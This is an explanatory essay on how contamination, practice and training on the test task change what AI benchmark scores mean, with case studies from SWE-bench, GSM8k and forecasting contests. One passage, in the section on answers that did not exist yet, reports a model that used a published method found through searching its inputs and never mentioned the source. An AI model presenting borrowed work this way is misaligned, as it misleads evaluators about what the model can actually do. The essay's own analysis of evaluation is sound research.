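# How rules about prior exposure and practice change what a capability evaluation means

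## Where experience enters a test score, and what a score can be used to claim

A capability evaluation is a test that researchers give an AI system to find out what it can do. The system answers questions, writes programs, solves puzzles or plays games, and the testers report a score, often the percentage of tasks it solved. The score depends partly on the system's abilities and partly on prior exposure, which is anything relevant to the tasks that the system or its builders encountered before the test. Some evaluations forbid any special preparation, while others let developers train on thousands of similar tasks, try each item many times, or connect the system to a search engine. The conclusions that a score can support depend on which of these rules applied.

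Suppose two systems, A and B, each solve 80 out of 100 puzzles. A had never attempted puzzles of this kind before the test, while B's developers had trained it on a thousand similar ones. Both systems would probably solve about 80 of another hundred puzzles of the same kind. If they were given a new kind of puzzle, A's score would be some reason to expect it to cope, since it has already coped with one unfamiliar kind, though one kind is a small sample. B's score would give hardly any guidance, because B might have solved 78 puzzles before its training, or 5, and still scored 80 afterwards. B isn't necessarily the weaker system.

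*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) sets out what a score on a benchmark (a standard test with fixed tasks and scoring) supports without further assumptions. The score estimates the system's average result on more items from the same source, provided that the items are independent of the system, drawn at random from one population, and numerous enough. If a system scores 80% on 100 items, the usual margin of error is about eight points either way, and on 10,000 items it is less than one point. The larger test gives a more precise estimate for the same kind of puzzle, but it doesn't settle how the system would do on other kinds. To keep the items independent of the system, testers use a held-out set, which they withhold from developers. The set is "semi-private" if testers send its items to outside companies' models during testing, since the items could leak on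 the way, and "fully private" if they do not.

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that validity belongs to a particular inference from a test, not to the test itself. Suppose a model does well on a legal benchmark. One could describe its success as general legal reasoning, skill at answering questions about a supplied text, or recognition of patterns in questions from familiar sources. All three descriptions fit the scored answers equally well. They lead to different predictions only when a lawyer asks for a memo that requires a live search for current law. Adding more questions of the same kind to the benchmark might never distinguish between them.

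### The points at which experience can enter

Exposure can begin before training. Developers who know a test's format, scoring rule or published sample items can choose data and designs that suit it, even if no item reaches the model. The next stage is pretraining, in which a language model learns from a very large collection of text. Contamination occurs when a system's training data includes test items, their answers or close copies of them. Developers may also train on the test task, using their knowledge of the kind of task but leaving out the actual items. B got its thousand puzzles this way. In self-play, the system creates its own experience by playing against itself or setting itself problems.

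A trained model usually takes a test through a harness, the software that feeds it observations, stores its memory, gives it tools and passes on its actions. A programmer who knows the test can write a strategy into the harness, so the system can be well prepared even if the model has had no special training. ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a report on a set of unfamiliar computer games for AI systems, calls both test-specific harnesses and training on lookalike games "domain-specific overfitting", because both can raise the score on one test without improving the system anywhere else.

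A system can also gain experience during the test. Many tests supply worked examples, and a system can learn from them by reading them or through test-time training, which uses them to update the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Some rules allow retries. A second attempt can benefit from feedback on the first, and even without feedback, a system allowed ten attempts has ten chances to be right. A system with access to the web or a collection of files can also look up background knowledge or the answer itself.

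Only some of this experience is practice in the strict sense, where the system attempts tasks and the results change it. A model that absorbs a leaked answer key has had exposure but no practice. Practice and exposure alone can produce the same score, but they give quite different grounds for expecting success on other tasks.

### Four claims that a score might support

People reading a score often want to know only how well a system currently performs on tasks like those in the test. A company that needs software to sort invoices can ignore how the system became good at sorting them. B's training does not undermine a claim about current performance, as long as the system on sale has had the same training and that training did not include the test items.

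A researcher choosing which of two models to build on may care more about how they perform after equal preparation. Direct evaluation, which tests each model as it is, can't isolate this, because a gap between two scores may only reflect a difference in practice. Train-before-test is meant to measure it by giving every model the same task-specific training before the test. Suppose A and B both score 80%, but only B has practised on a thousand similar puzzles. After the same practice, A might reach 95% or might not improve at all, and the tied scores don't help predict which.

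An evaluator may also want to know the most a system could do, for example out of worry that somebody will eventually elicit a dangerous ability from a model. An upper-bound evaluation looks for that maximum by allowing every available preparation. Each success shows that the system can do at least that much, but it is harder to show that the system can do no more, because there may be a better preparation that nobody tried.

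The most demanding claim is novel-situation competence, the ability to do well on tasks that neither the system nor its developers prepared for. Even small departures from the original test can change a score. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss an experiment in which researchers rebuilt ImageNet, an image recognition test, by following the original method for collecting pictures. Existing models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, although their ranking held. The stable ranking is useful evidence of progress in recognising photographs, but it is far from being evidence about a kind of task the models have never met.

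Whether a high or a low score is more informative about these claims depends on the rule. Under a strict rule that forbids preparation, a high score is good evidence of competence in novel situations if the rule was followed, because preparation, the easiest alternative explanation, is ruled out. A low score under the same rule is ambiguous, because the system may lack the ability or may have been thrown off by an odd answer format, which an hour of practice might have fixed. Under a permissive rule, a high score may come from preparation alone, while a low score despite ample preparation is hard to explain by anything other than a lack of ability.

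The Fragile Families Challenge of 2017 invited researchers to predict how the lives of teenagers would turn out, using survey data on more than 4,200 families, and they submitted 160 models. On a scale where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best model scored 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for lay-offs. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that these scores support the conclusion that life outcomes are unpredictable only if the models were diverse enough, the dataset was large enough, and the survey measured the features that matter. A claim about the most a system could do needs the same sort of support when it rests on a low score.

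### Performance and competence

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) borrows the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, what a system knows, and performance, what it does when prompted to use that knowledge. A test-taker's behaviour may not show everything it knows. Babies, for example, drop their toys as if they had no idea that things fall, but they stare for longer at a puppet show in which an object floats without support, apparently because it surprises them. They had the knowledge, but poor control of their hands hid it. In contrast, the chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky seems to have lacked the competence itself. Chimpanzees may have the wrong vocal tract for speech, so researchers tried to teach Nim sign language instead. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Because he failed even when he didn't have to speak,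 it is safer to conclude that the competence was missing.

The method also applies to machines. Firestone describes a study in which researchers trained nine image-recognition networks on puzzles about abstract shapes. The networks easily learned to judge whether two objects touch or whether one encloses the other, but all nine stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes are the same. They had been trained on that problem and had only two possible answers, the same two that people get. Firestone interprets this as a deep difference from human vision, which seems right for networks of that design.

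Another of Firestone's cases is less clear. Networks of this type used to classify a cat-shaped object with elephant skin as an elephant, where people answer "cat". Researchers then trained networks on pictures in which texture was useless as a clue, and these networks classified by shape. Firestone concludes that the networks could have used shape all along, but didn't until their environment required it. Yet because the researchers used new training, the experiment shows only that such networks can learn to rely on shape, which is a claim about performance after preparation. Retraining can't show whether the original networks already had the competence.

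A test-taker can also fail despite having the competence being tested. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, compare a student who passes by cheating with one who knows the material but fails out of anxiety. Undeserved success can also happen without cheating, as with the traveller in *Representation in large language models* (2025) who has no map and finds the way by a rule about turning right. Millière and Rathkopf complain that AI researchers use the distinction between competence and performance almost exclusively to explain away successes, and seldom to excuse failures. Test conditions can add to this imbalance. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that people in experiments often receive instructions and practice trials, while models face the same tasks without examples.

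Evaluators could also give the models a practice round, but it is hard to know how much practice to allow. Two trial items may teach a system how to enter its answers, but if it gets two hundred, it may learn the task itself, and there is no obvious line between the two. An evaluator who wants to see competence has to permit some practice, even though any practice weakens the claim that the tasks were new.

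### Chollet's measure of intelligence

François Chollet, the AI researcher who devised the ARC puzzles (coloured grids in which the solver must work out a hidden rule from a few examples), tried to include exposure in the measurement itself. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he starts from the observation that a system given unlimited training data, or unlimited hand-coded knowledge, can reach almost any level of skill at a fixed task with little ability to handle anything else. A chess program may beat every human player and be unable to learn draughts. Its skill is real but comes largely from the intelligence of its programmers.

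Chollet therefore grades systems by the kind of novelty they can handle. The lowest grade is no generalisation, as in a program that plays noughts and crosses from a complete table of positions and so never faces uncertainty. Local generalisation means handling new instances of a known task, as when a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs correctly labels a new photograph. Broad generalisation covers a whole category of related tasks, including situations nobody foresaw. A robot that could make coffee in any stranger's kitchen would have it. Extreme generalisation covers tasks that share only abstract features with anything met before. Chollet's examples are living creatures, especially humans.

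At each level, a situation may be new to the system but familiar to its developers, who anticipated it and built in a response. Chollet calls success in such cases system-centric generalisation. Developer-aware generalisation is the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developers have encountered. This stricter standard matters for test rules because a developer's foresight can prepare a system for a test just as training data can. A held-out set guarantees only that the items are new to the system. If its puzzles closely resemble published ones, developers can prepare for them without seeing the hidden items.

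In simplified form, the measure is:

intelligence ≈ average over many tasks of [skill gained × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

Priors are the relevant knowledge a system starts with, and experience is the relevant information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty measures how far the test is from the training. Chollet defines it using the lengths of computer programs. Let S be the shortest program that solves the test task, and T the shortest program that best solves the training tasks. H(S) is the length of S, and H(S | T) is the length of what must still be written to produce S once T is available. The difficulty is H(S | T) ÷ H(S). It is 0 if the training solution already solves the test, and 1 if the training solution is of no use there.

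In an invented example, A and B both have a skill of 0.8 and priors of 0.2. A has had little experience (0.1) and faces a large step from what it knows (0.9), so its value for this task is 0.8 × 0.9 ÷ (0.2 + 0.1), or 2.4. B has had a great deal of experience (0.8) and faces a small step (0.2), so its value is 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8), or 0.16. A's value is fifteen times B's, though both scored 80%. B's value would be the same if its thousand puzzles had been built into its initial design instead of learned in training, because priors and experience are added together in the denominator.

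Some critics doubt that this quantity should be called intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to Chollet in the form of a dialogue, accepts that learning efficiently is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it. That objection matters little here, because one can still assess skill relative to exposure without calling the result "intelligence".

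A more serious problem is that nobody can compute the measure. Three of the formula's terms depend on the length of the shortest program for a task, and mathematicians have proved that no general procedure can find this length for every task. Nobody could list all the relevant information in a language model's pretraining data, either. Chollet answers that computable approximations could replace the exact lengths, and that the formula is in any case a "North Star" for people who design tests. Designers who follow it would keep the required priors few and explicit, limit the experience available for each task, and test on hidden tasks that developers can't anticipate. The original ARC puzzles are designed this way, though Chollet concedes that they don't quantify generalisation difficulty.

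The formula has influenced how tests are designed. ARC-AGI-3 scores action efficiency, meaning how few moves a system needs in an unfamiliar game compared with people. Moves are easy to count, but they reflect only the experience a system gathers during the test. For earlier experience, the ARC Prize Foundation relies on a rule that its official leaderboard reports general-purpose systems without special preparation for the games. Outsiders can't fully check what a company's developers knew or what they trained on, so the foundation promises to discount gains from direct targeting only "to the extent possible".

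## Test items in the training data

Researchers post the questions and answers of most benchmarks online so that others can use them, and AI companies collect pretraining text from the same web. A test item can therefore enter the training data unintentionally, as the original test file, a copy in somebody's project or a forum discussion of the solution. Test items also leak into the smaller datasets that developers later use to refine a model. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish that data. At least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a test made of logic puzzles, appeared word for word in a dataset from the last stage of training. The Olmo team had screened its data for test items, and it has since corrected the error.

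Some tests consist of material that was public before the test existed. The best-known is SWE-bench, a programming test that uses real bugs from 12 open-source Python projects. For each task, the model receives a project's code as it stood before programmers fixed a particular bug, along with the issue, the text in which somebody reported the problem. The model has to write a patch, a change to the code that solves the problem, without seeing the tests that will grade it. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. Others already pass and should still pass, which shows that the patch hasn't broken something else. The model gets credit only if all of them pass.

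The testers also hold the "gold patch", the fix that the project's own programmers wrote. But the gold patch has usually been on GitHub for years. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, examined SWE-bench Verified, a hand-checked subset of 500 tasks. Half of its issues date from 2020 or earlier, and nearly half come from a single project, the web framework Django. They think it is safe to assume that all current models have trained on the projects' code, and probably on the issues too.

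### How much a leak adds to a score

The score on a contaminated test mixes two accuracies:

score = c × a_seen + (1 − c) × a_unseen

Here c is the share of test items that the system saw in training, a_seen is its accuracy on those items, and a_unseen is its accuracy on the rest. Suppose a system scores 80%, saw 30% of the items and got 98% of those right. The seen items contribute 0.30 × 0.98 = 0.294 to the score, which leaves 0.506 for the other 70%. Its accuracy on unseen items is therefore 0.506 ÷ 0.70, or about 72%, so the leak added about 8 points. If the system had seen 60% of the items and still scored 80%, its accuracy on the rest would be only 53%.

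Outsiders seldom know c or a_seen for a commercial model, so they can rarely do this calculation. Even with both numbers, 72% predicts the result on a fresh test only if the seen and unseen items are equally hard, and they may not be. Spiesberger and colleagues found that the easier problems in CodeForces, a set of competition programming problems, were more likely to have a close copy in the training data. If the leaked items are the easy ones, the system would have solved many of them anyway, and 72% describes only its performance on the harder items that remain.

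A model does not retain everything in its training data. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained small language models from scratch and put questions from seven benchmarks into the training text, between 4 and 144 times each. They kept another 10,000 questions out for comparison. Their largest model, with 1.6 billion parameters (weights), correctly answered 52% of the held-out questions, 68% of those that appeared 4 times and 95% of those that appeared 144 times. For a model half that size, the researchers estimate that including 10,000 questions once each could add as much as 3 points, though the questions would make up only about 0.003% of the training data.

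Those models were trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, the amount recommended by a rule of thumb called "Chinchilla". Developers now usually train for much longer, which can make the advantage fade. In one run, Bordt and colleagues inserted the questions fairly early and then continued training on clean text for five times the Chinchilla amount. By the end, the model had no advantage even on questions repeated 144 times. They also inserted questions four times into the training of OLMo-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. Its accuracy on them rose by 17 points on average, but 87% of that gain disappeared over the first 13% of the remaining training. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeated part of this work, also found a lot of forgetting, although the advantage on questions repeated 144 times remained statistically significant.

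A leak doesn't by itself make a score worthless, because a model can forget leaked questions as training continues. But models are less likely to forget questions from a test like SWE-bench. Larger models gained more from a leak than smaller ones trained on the same data, and the models best remembered questions that recurred throughout training, as text about popular software probably does. When a leak occurs in the final stage of training, as with the ZebraLogic puzzles, the model also has little training left in which to forget it.

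### Searching for copies

When the training data is available, the most direct check is to search it for the test items. Developers usually look for shared strings of text. For GPT-3, OpenAI looked for runs of 13 words that appeared in both the training data and a test. This kind of search catches exact copies but misses a reworded question, or the same program with different variable names.

Spiesberger and colleagues call a training item a semantic duplicate of a test item if it is worded differently but learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. They call exposure to such duplicates "soft contamination". For example, one exercise in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, asks for a function that flattens a nested list. The training data for the language model Olmo contains a function that does exactly this, with different names and a slightly different method.

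To find duplicates of this sort, they searched all of Olmo 3's later training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data. They used a model to turn each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, found the passages closest to each test item, and had a language model judge which were true duplicates. They found at least one duplicate for every MBPP task and for 76% of the CodeForces problems. They also ran the filters that AI companies have described in their reports, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

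The figure for MBPP is less alarming than it sounds, because flattening a list is such a common exercise that any large collection of code will include it, as will most programming courses. This makes it hard to distinguish a leak from ordinary teaching material. How far the benefit of exposure spreads to other test items matters more for interpreting a score. Spiesberger and colleagues measured this by training Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of a benchmark and then testing it on both halves.

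On MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories such as murder mysteries, accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, and it rose as much on the half without duplicates in the training data as on the half with them. On MBPP, exact copies raised accuracy by 17 points on the copied tasks and by only 2 on the others, while semantic duplicates raised it by 9 and 7 points respectively. In a further experiment, ordinary training data included four duplicates of each copied MuSR item per 10,000 examples, a rate the researchers consider realistic. Three models trained on this mix scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half than they did after clean training, though part of the gap for Olmo 3 arose because its score fell after clean training.

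These results undermine a simple use of the mixture formula. If duplicates of some items help with the others, a_unseen is inflated, and 72% would overestimate how the system would have done without the leak. It is less certain whether the extra skill extends beyond the benchmark. The gains on MuSR didn't carry over to a similar test of detective stories, but Olmo 3 did little better than guessing on that test before and after, so the test was unlikely to show a modest improvement. Duplicates of MBPP tasks raised the score on a second programming test from 55% to 67%.

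Test designers can make test items easier to find in training data by putting a canary string, a unique and meaningless sequence of characters, into every file of the test. Developers can then delete any document that contains it. If a model can later complete the string from its first few characters, some file containing it was in the training data, though that file may not have included any test items. The method depends on developers filtering their data, and it fails when somebody copies a question without the string. SWE-bench's designers took their tasks from GitHub pages that never had a canary.

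### Comparing old items with new ones

Outsiders can't search the training data of most commercial models, so they infer exposure from the models' behaviour. One method is to write a new test that matches the old one and see whether models score lower on it. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did this for GSM8k, a popular set of school maths problems that OpenAI published in 2021. The new test, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems, all written by people without help from language models.

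*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* compares models' scores on GSM8k with their scores on GSM1k, a set of newly written problems. The comparison depends on the two sets being equally difficult. Writers were asked for problems with the same number of steps as the originals, and some problems were discarded so that the answers would be of similar size. People shown four old problems and a new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. People working against the clock solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old ones. Two language models released before GSM8k did about equally well on both sets.

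Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems than on GSM8k, and almost all the Phi and Mistral models showed a gap. Models that assigned a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8k problems tended to have larger gaps, which suggests that they had partly memorised the problems. The leading models of 2024 showed hardly any gap. Zhang and colleagues suspect that those models had learned enough arithmetic for leaked problems to make no difference. Their reason is that Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a gap, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. Even models with a large gap had learned something general. Phi-2, for example, scored 6% lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them.

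A model may have seen the test items in training even if it scores just as well on new ones. If training on some MuSR stories helps equally with all MuSR stories, the model's score would not drop on a freshly written set of similar stories. A parallel test like this detects only an advantage confined to particular items.

Writing a matched test by hand is expensive, so testers often use items that appeared after a model's training cutoff, the date at which its training data ends, but these items may also be harder. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang et al., 2026) reports that GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, solved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified but only 17.3% of 110 similar tasks that appeared after the model's release. Exposure may not explain the whole gap of about 30 points, because the newer tasks come from another collection and nobody had matched their difficulty.

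Chen and colleagues tested models on each task and on a disguised version of it. They reworded the issue, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote the part near the bug, without changing what the program did. A class called QuerySet, for example, might become LedgerSuite. On SWE-bench Verified, the disguise lowered the scores of four models by 6.0 to 14.4 points. Renaming caused most of the drop, while rewording the issue made almost no difference. In one Django task, the model took 217 actions instead of 37 to navigate the disguised code, though it produced the same patch. On the 110 newer tasks, GPT-5.4-mini scored 17.3% with and without the disguise.

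The main reason to think that the disguise removes familiarity, and doesn't simply make the work harder, is that the score on new tasks didn't change. This evidence is rather thin, because GPT-5.4-mini solved only 19 of the new tasks. Losing about a quarter of them, as it did on the older test, would have meant a drop of four or five tasks, which chance could hide. Misleading names would also slow down a programmer who had never seen the project, since a class called LedgerSuite doesn't sound like it handles database queries. The disguise also takes away knowledge of the project along with memory of the particular bug, though only the memory comes from a leaked item.

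### Asking the model what it remembers

Recall probes test for memory of the items themselves. The tester withholds information needed to work out an answer and checks whether the model can answer anyway. Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave ten models the text of an issue and the name of the project, without any of the code, and asked which file needed changing. The best model named a correct file for 76% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. For issues from seven other popular projects, no model got above 53%.

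A programmer who knows Django well could also guess the right file fairly often, so a correct guess doesn't prove a leak. However, the models' accuracy ranged from 60% to 76% on SWE-bench Verified, but from 50% to 68% on newer issues from the same projects. This suggests that the models had learned about the projects in general and also about some of the particular tasks. Liang and colleagues found a sharper difference when they removed whole functions from the code and asked the models to rewrite them. Up to 35% of the five-token sequences in a model's answer matched the original on SWE-bench Verified, compared with at most 18% on the newer issues.

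They also showed models the lines just before each fix and asked them to continue. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one piece of the real fix exactly in 31.6% of tasks, and o3-mini did so in 11.7%. Some of these matches may be coincidental, because many fixes are only a few lines long and may have one obvious solution. It is hard to know how many without running the same test on newer issues.

A probe that finds no memorized items is weak evidence that a test is clean. The model may have learned something useful from a leaked solution without being able to recite it, or it may recite the solution only when a tester finds the right wording. A probe that does find a memorized item shows that the model has seen it, but doesn't measure how much the memory raised the model's score.

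### Faulty tests and exposure on SWE-bench

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) presents evidence of leaks and of a different problem. OpenAI had created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having software engineers review 1,699 of the original tasks and keeping 500. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to limits in the models' abilities.

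OpenAI's engineers reviewed 138 tasks that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Those 82 tasks make up about 16% of the full set, well above the 5% to 10% that Brand and Denain had estimated in 2025.

In 35.5% of the reviewed tasks, the tests were so narrow that they rejected correct solutions. One task's tests try to load a function called `get_annotation`, a name the issue never mentions, so a correct patch that names the function differently fails. In another 18.8%, the tests were too broad and checked for things outside the description. One task describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a patch that fixed three faults. Another 5.1% of the tasks had other problems.

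To test for prior exposure, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task for up to 15 turns, changing tactics as it went. All three recalled the fix or the problem text for some tasks. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for a Django bug after seeing a short piece of the description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the old code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given little more than a task's ID, reproduced details of the description and the fix. OpenAI published these as examples and didn't say how many tasks each model could recall.

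A test that rejects correct patches lowers the score of a system that can do the work, while exposure raises the score of a system that perhaps can't. Exposure also helps more when a test is faulty, because remembering the original fix may be the only reliable way to pass. OpenAI noticed this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests require a new `edit_only` parameter, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning referred to Django adding `edit_only` in about version 4.1, and its solution included the parameter.

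Faulty tests and remembered fixes can together put a weaker programmer ahead of a stronger one. Suppose that 16 of 100 tasks have tests that nobody can pass without knowing the original fix. A perfect programmer who has never seen the tasks scores 84. A weaker programmer who solves 70 of the other tasks and remembers all 16 fixes scores 86. If the testers repaired the faulty tests, the perfect programmer would score 100 and the weaker one would still score 86. If they instead erased the weaker programmer's memory of the fixes and left the tests alone, the scores would be 84 and 70. The order would be right, but the perfect programmer's score would be 16 points too low. The weaker one's would be about 13 points too low, assuming they could solve the same share of the 16 tasks, once repaired, as of the other 84.

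OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected prior exposure, stopped reporting the score and recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro. There is good evidence that exposure contributed to the gains, especially the last few points before the ceiling. The size of its contribution is uncertain, because a handful of recalled fixes isn't enough to work out how much of a score of 80% depends on memory. The drops that Chen and colleagues measured are the closest thing to an estimate, but they come from other models and partly reflect general familiarity with the projects.

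SWE-Bench Pro had longer tasks, and OpenAI's probes found fewer and milder signs of exposure. No model could reproduce a complete fix. The best score on its 731 public tasks then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the company also audited this test. Software agents working under human supervision judged 200 of the tasks (27.4%) to be broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the test.

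This time the problems were mostly in the tasks. As before, some had tests that were too strict or descriptions that left out a requirement. Others had tests that checked too little, so an incomplete patch could pass, which raises scores even without prior exposure. The best score, 80%, is a little suspicious. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a system that solved every sound task and no others would get 70%, so at least 10 of the 80 points must come from broken tasks. Lenient tests could account for some of those points, and good guesses about missing requirements or memory of the original code could account for others. OpenAI doesn't break the score down this way.

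### Answers that did not exist yet

Testers can avoid leaks by asking for something that nobody had published when the model was trained, such as solutions to new mathematics problems. Castelvecchi reported in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (June 2026) that the best model tested scored 6 out of 10 on First Proof, a set of problems that were new to the models. Such a test doesn't stay free of leaks for long, because the training data of later models may include its published solutions.

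*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which models had to invent a method for improving a language model after pretraining. The testers compared each attempt with a method that human researchers had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the human researchers' paper and had no internet access. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how slow its own method was. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

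While Epoch AI was finishing its write-up, companies released newer models whose training data probably included the paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score, with a method it derived from a partial reconstruction of the published one. It never mentioned the source, but it had searched the code it was given for the method's abbreviation. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to build the published method and gave up after several bad results. Neither model matched the original method. The instructions and scoring were the same for both generations, but the newer models' results measure how well they carry out a known idea and are almost no evidence of whether they can invent one. A chart of all four scores would appear to show progress in invention that the test hadn't measured.

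Forecasting contests avoid this problem while their questions are open. If a question asks whether a bill will pass by August, no training data from May can contain the answer. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of the ten best AI bots with a team of ten professional forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. They had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Leaked answers can't explain the bots' improvement. But four of the ten professionals individually outscored every bot.

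Keeping test questions out of the training data doesn't guarantee a fair comparison with people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares models with "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of prediction. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has had to estimate how they would do on later questions, and the estimate becomes less reliable as time passes.

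Prior exposure can also help a forecaster who doesn't know the outcome. FutureSearch, a company that tests how well models do research and make predictions, points out that a model with a later training cutoff knows more about recent news, so it can search for the right things more quickly. Two models can therefore take the same uncontaminated test with quite different amounts of relevant background.

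Forecasting contests also reuse the same types of question. FutureSearch found that many wins in its own tests came from correctly answering "no" when asked whether something would happen by a deadline. A developer could teach a model that habit using thousands of old questions with known outcomes, none of which would have to appear in the contest. A good result shows that the bot didn't get its answers from a leak, but it may still depend heavily on practice with questions of the same type.

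## Training on the same kind of task: unequal, equal or as much as possible

Developers train on the test task when they train a forecasting bot on thousands of old questions, or train a model on large numbers of puzzles made to resemble those in ARC. Most benchmarks have no rule against this. Much of it is ordinary product development, since a company that wants its model to answer questions has good reason to train it on questions and answers.

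*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) gives several examples of training on the same kind of task. The developers of Qwen, a Chinese family of models, added sample instructions and responses to their pretraining text. The makers of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their pretraining text to look more like question answering. Google and Meta chose the mixtures of text for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by their effect on benchmark results. Outsiders would struggle to detect this last practice, because a mixture can suit a test without containing any test-style questions.

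Developers do all this to different degrees and publish little about it. Testers can compare the models as they are, give every model the same extra training, or prepare one model as thoroughly as they can.

### Comparing models with unequal preparation

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured the effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on many academic subjects, and GSM8k, a school maths test. They collected 56 base models (pretrained models that have not yet been turned into chatbots), ranging from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They split the models at November 2023 because developers' technical reports began to mention practices like Qwen's around then. Moving the split two months either way made little difference.

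A model's score also depends on how much computing power its developers spent on pretraining, so the comparison had to be at equal compute. The researchers estimated compute as six operations for every parameter and every token of training text. A model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens would need about 8.4 × 10²² operations. They then fitted this equation:

A = α max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r

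A is a model's accuracy, C is its pretraining compute, and r is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 25% on MMLU because each question has four options. c_e is the value of log C at which models start to do better than guessing. The first term is zero up to that point, and beyond it accuracy rises by α for each unit of log C. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute.

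As an invented example, suppose the logarithm is to base 10, c_e is 22 and α is 0.2. An older model with 10²³ operations would score 0.2 × (23 − 22) + 0.25, or 45%. If θ is 0.07, a newer model with the same compute would score 52%.

The estimates of θ were 7 points on MMLU and 19 points on GSM8k, which made it look as if developers had become much better at turning compute into ability. The researchers then trained all 56 models on the same data before testing them again. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8k about 600,000 maths problems. The gap shrank to half a point on each test, too little to distinguish from zero. Older models gained far more from the training, some rising more than ten points from guessing level, while newer ones gained little. One would expect this if the newer models had already had most of the practice.

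After the training, models with more compute still scored much higher than models with less, so the training had not simply pushed every model to the same ceiling. To check on MMLU whether the training settings had suited the older models better, the researchers let each newer model use the best of five learning rates (how strongly each example changes the weights) and kept the older models on their original settings. The gap between the two groups was still only half a point.

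### Recreating the gap

If extra practice explains the newer models' lead, giving older models that practice should produce a similar lead. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues trained copies of the larger pre-November 2023 models on the same practice data and compared them with the originals. The copies led by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8k, slightly more than the newer models had. After both groups were trained further, the lead fell to 0.6 points on each test.

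The researchers also changed the format of two other tests, ARC Challenge (a set of school science questions, unrelated to Chollet's puzzles) and HellaSwag (a test of common sense). Both normally use a "cloze" format, in which the tester measures the probability the model assigns to each possible answer as a continuation of the question, without showing it a list of options. In this format, newer and older models of equal compute did about equally well. When the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, newer models led by 12 points on ARC Challenge and 11 on HellaSwag. Giving all the models practice on multiple-choice questions removed most of that lead. The researchers also made the reverse change, converting MMLU from multiple choice to cloze format, and the newer models' lead fell from about 7 points to less than 1.

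Contamination is hard to square with these results. The questions and answers were the same in both formats, so a model that had memorised them should have had some advantage in cloze format as well. Newer models mostly seem to have been better at picking a letter from a list. GSM8k isn't a multiple-choice test and wasn't converted to another format in this way, so the evidence against contamination is weaker there. Some of the 19 points could have come from leaked problems, because giving every model plenty of maths training might hide that advantage too.

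A leak helps mainly with the leaked items, while practice on a task can help with every item of that kind, including items nobody has written yet. New or secret questions therefore offer little protection against the effects of practice, and a comparison like the one between GSM8k and GSM1k wouldn't reveal them.

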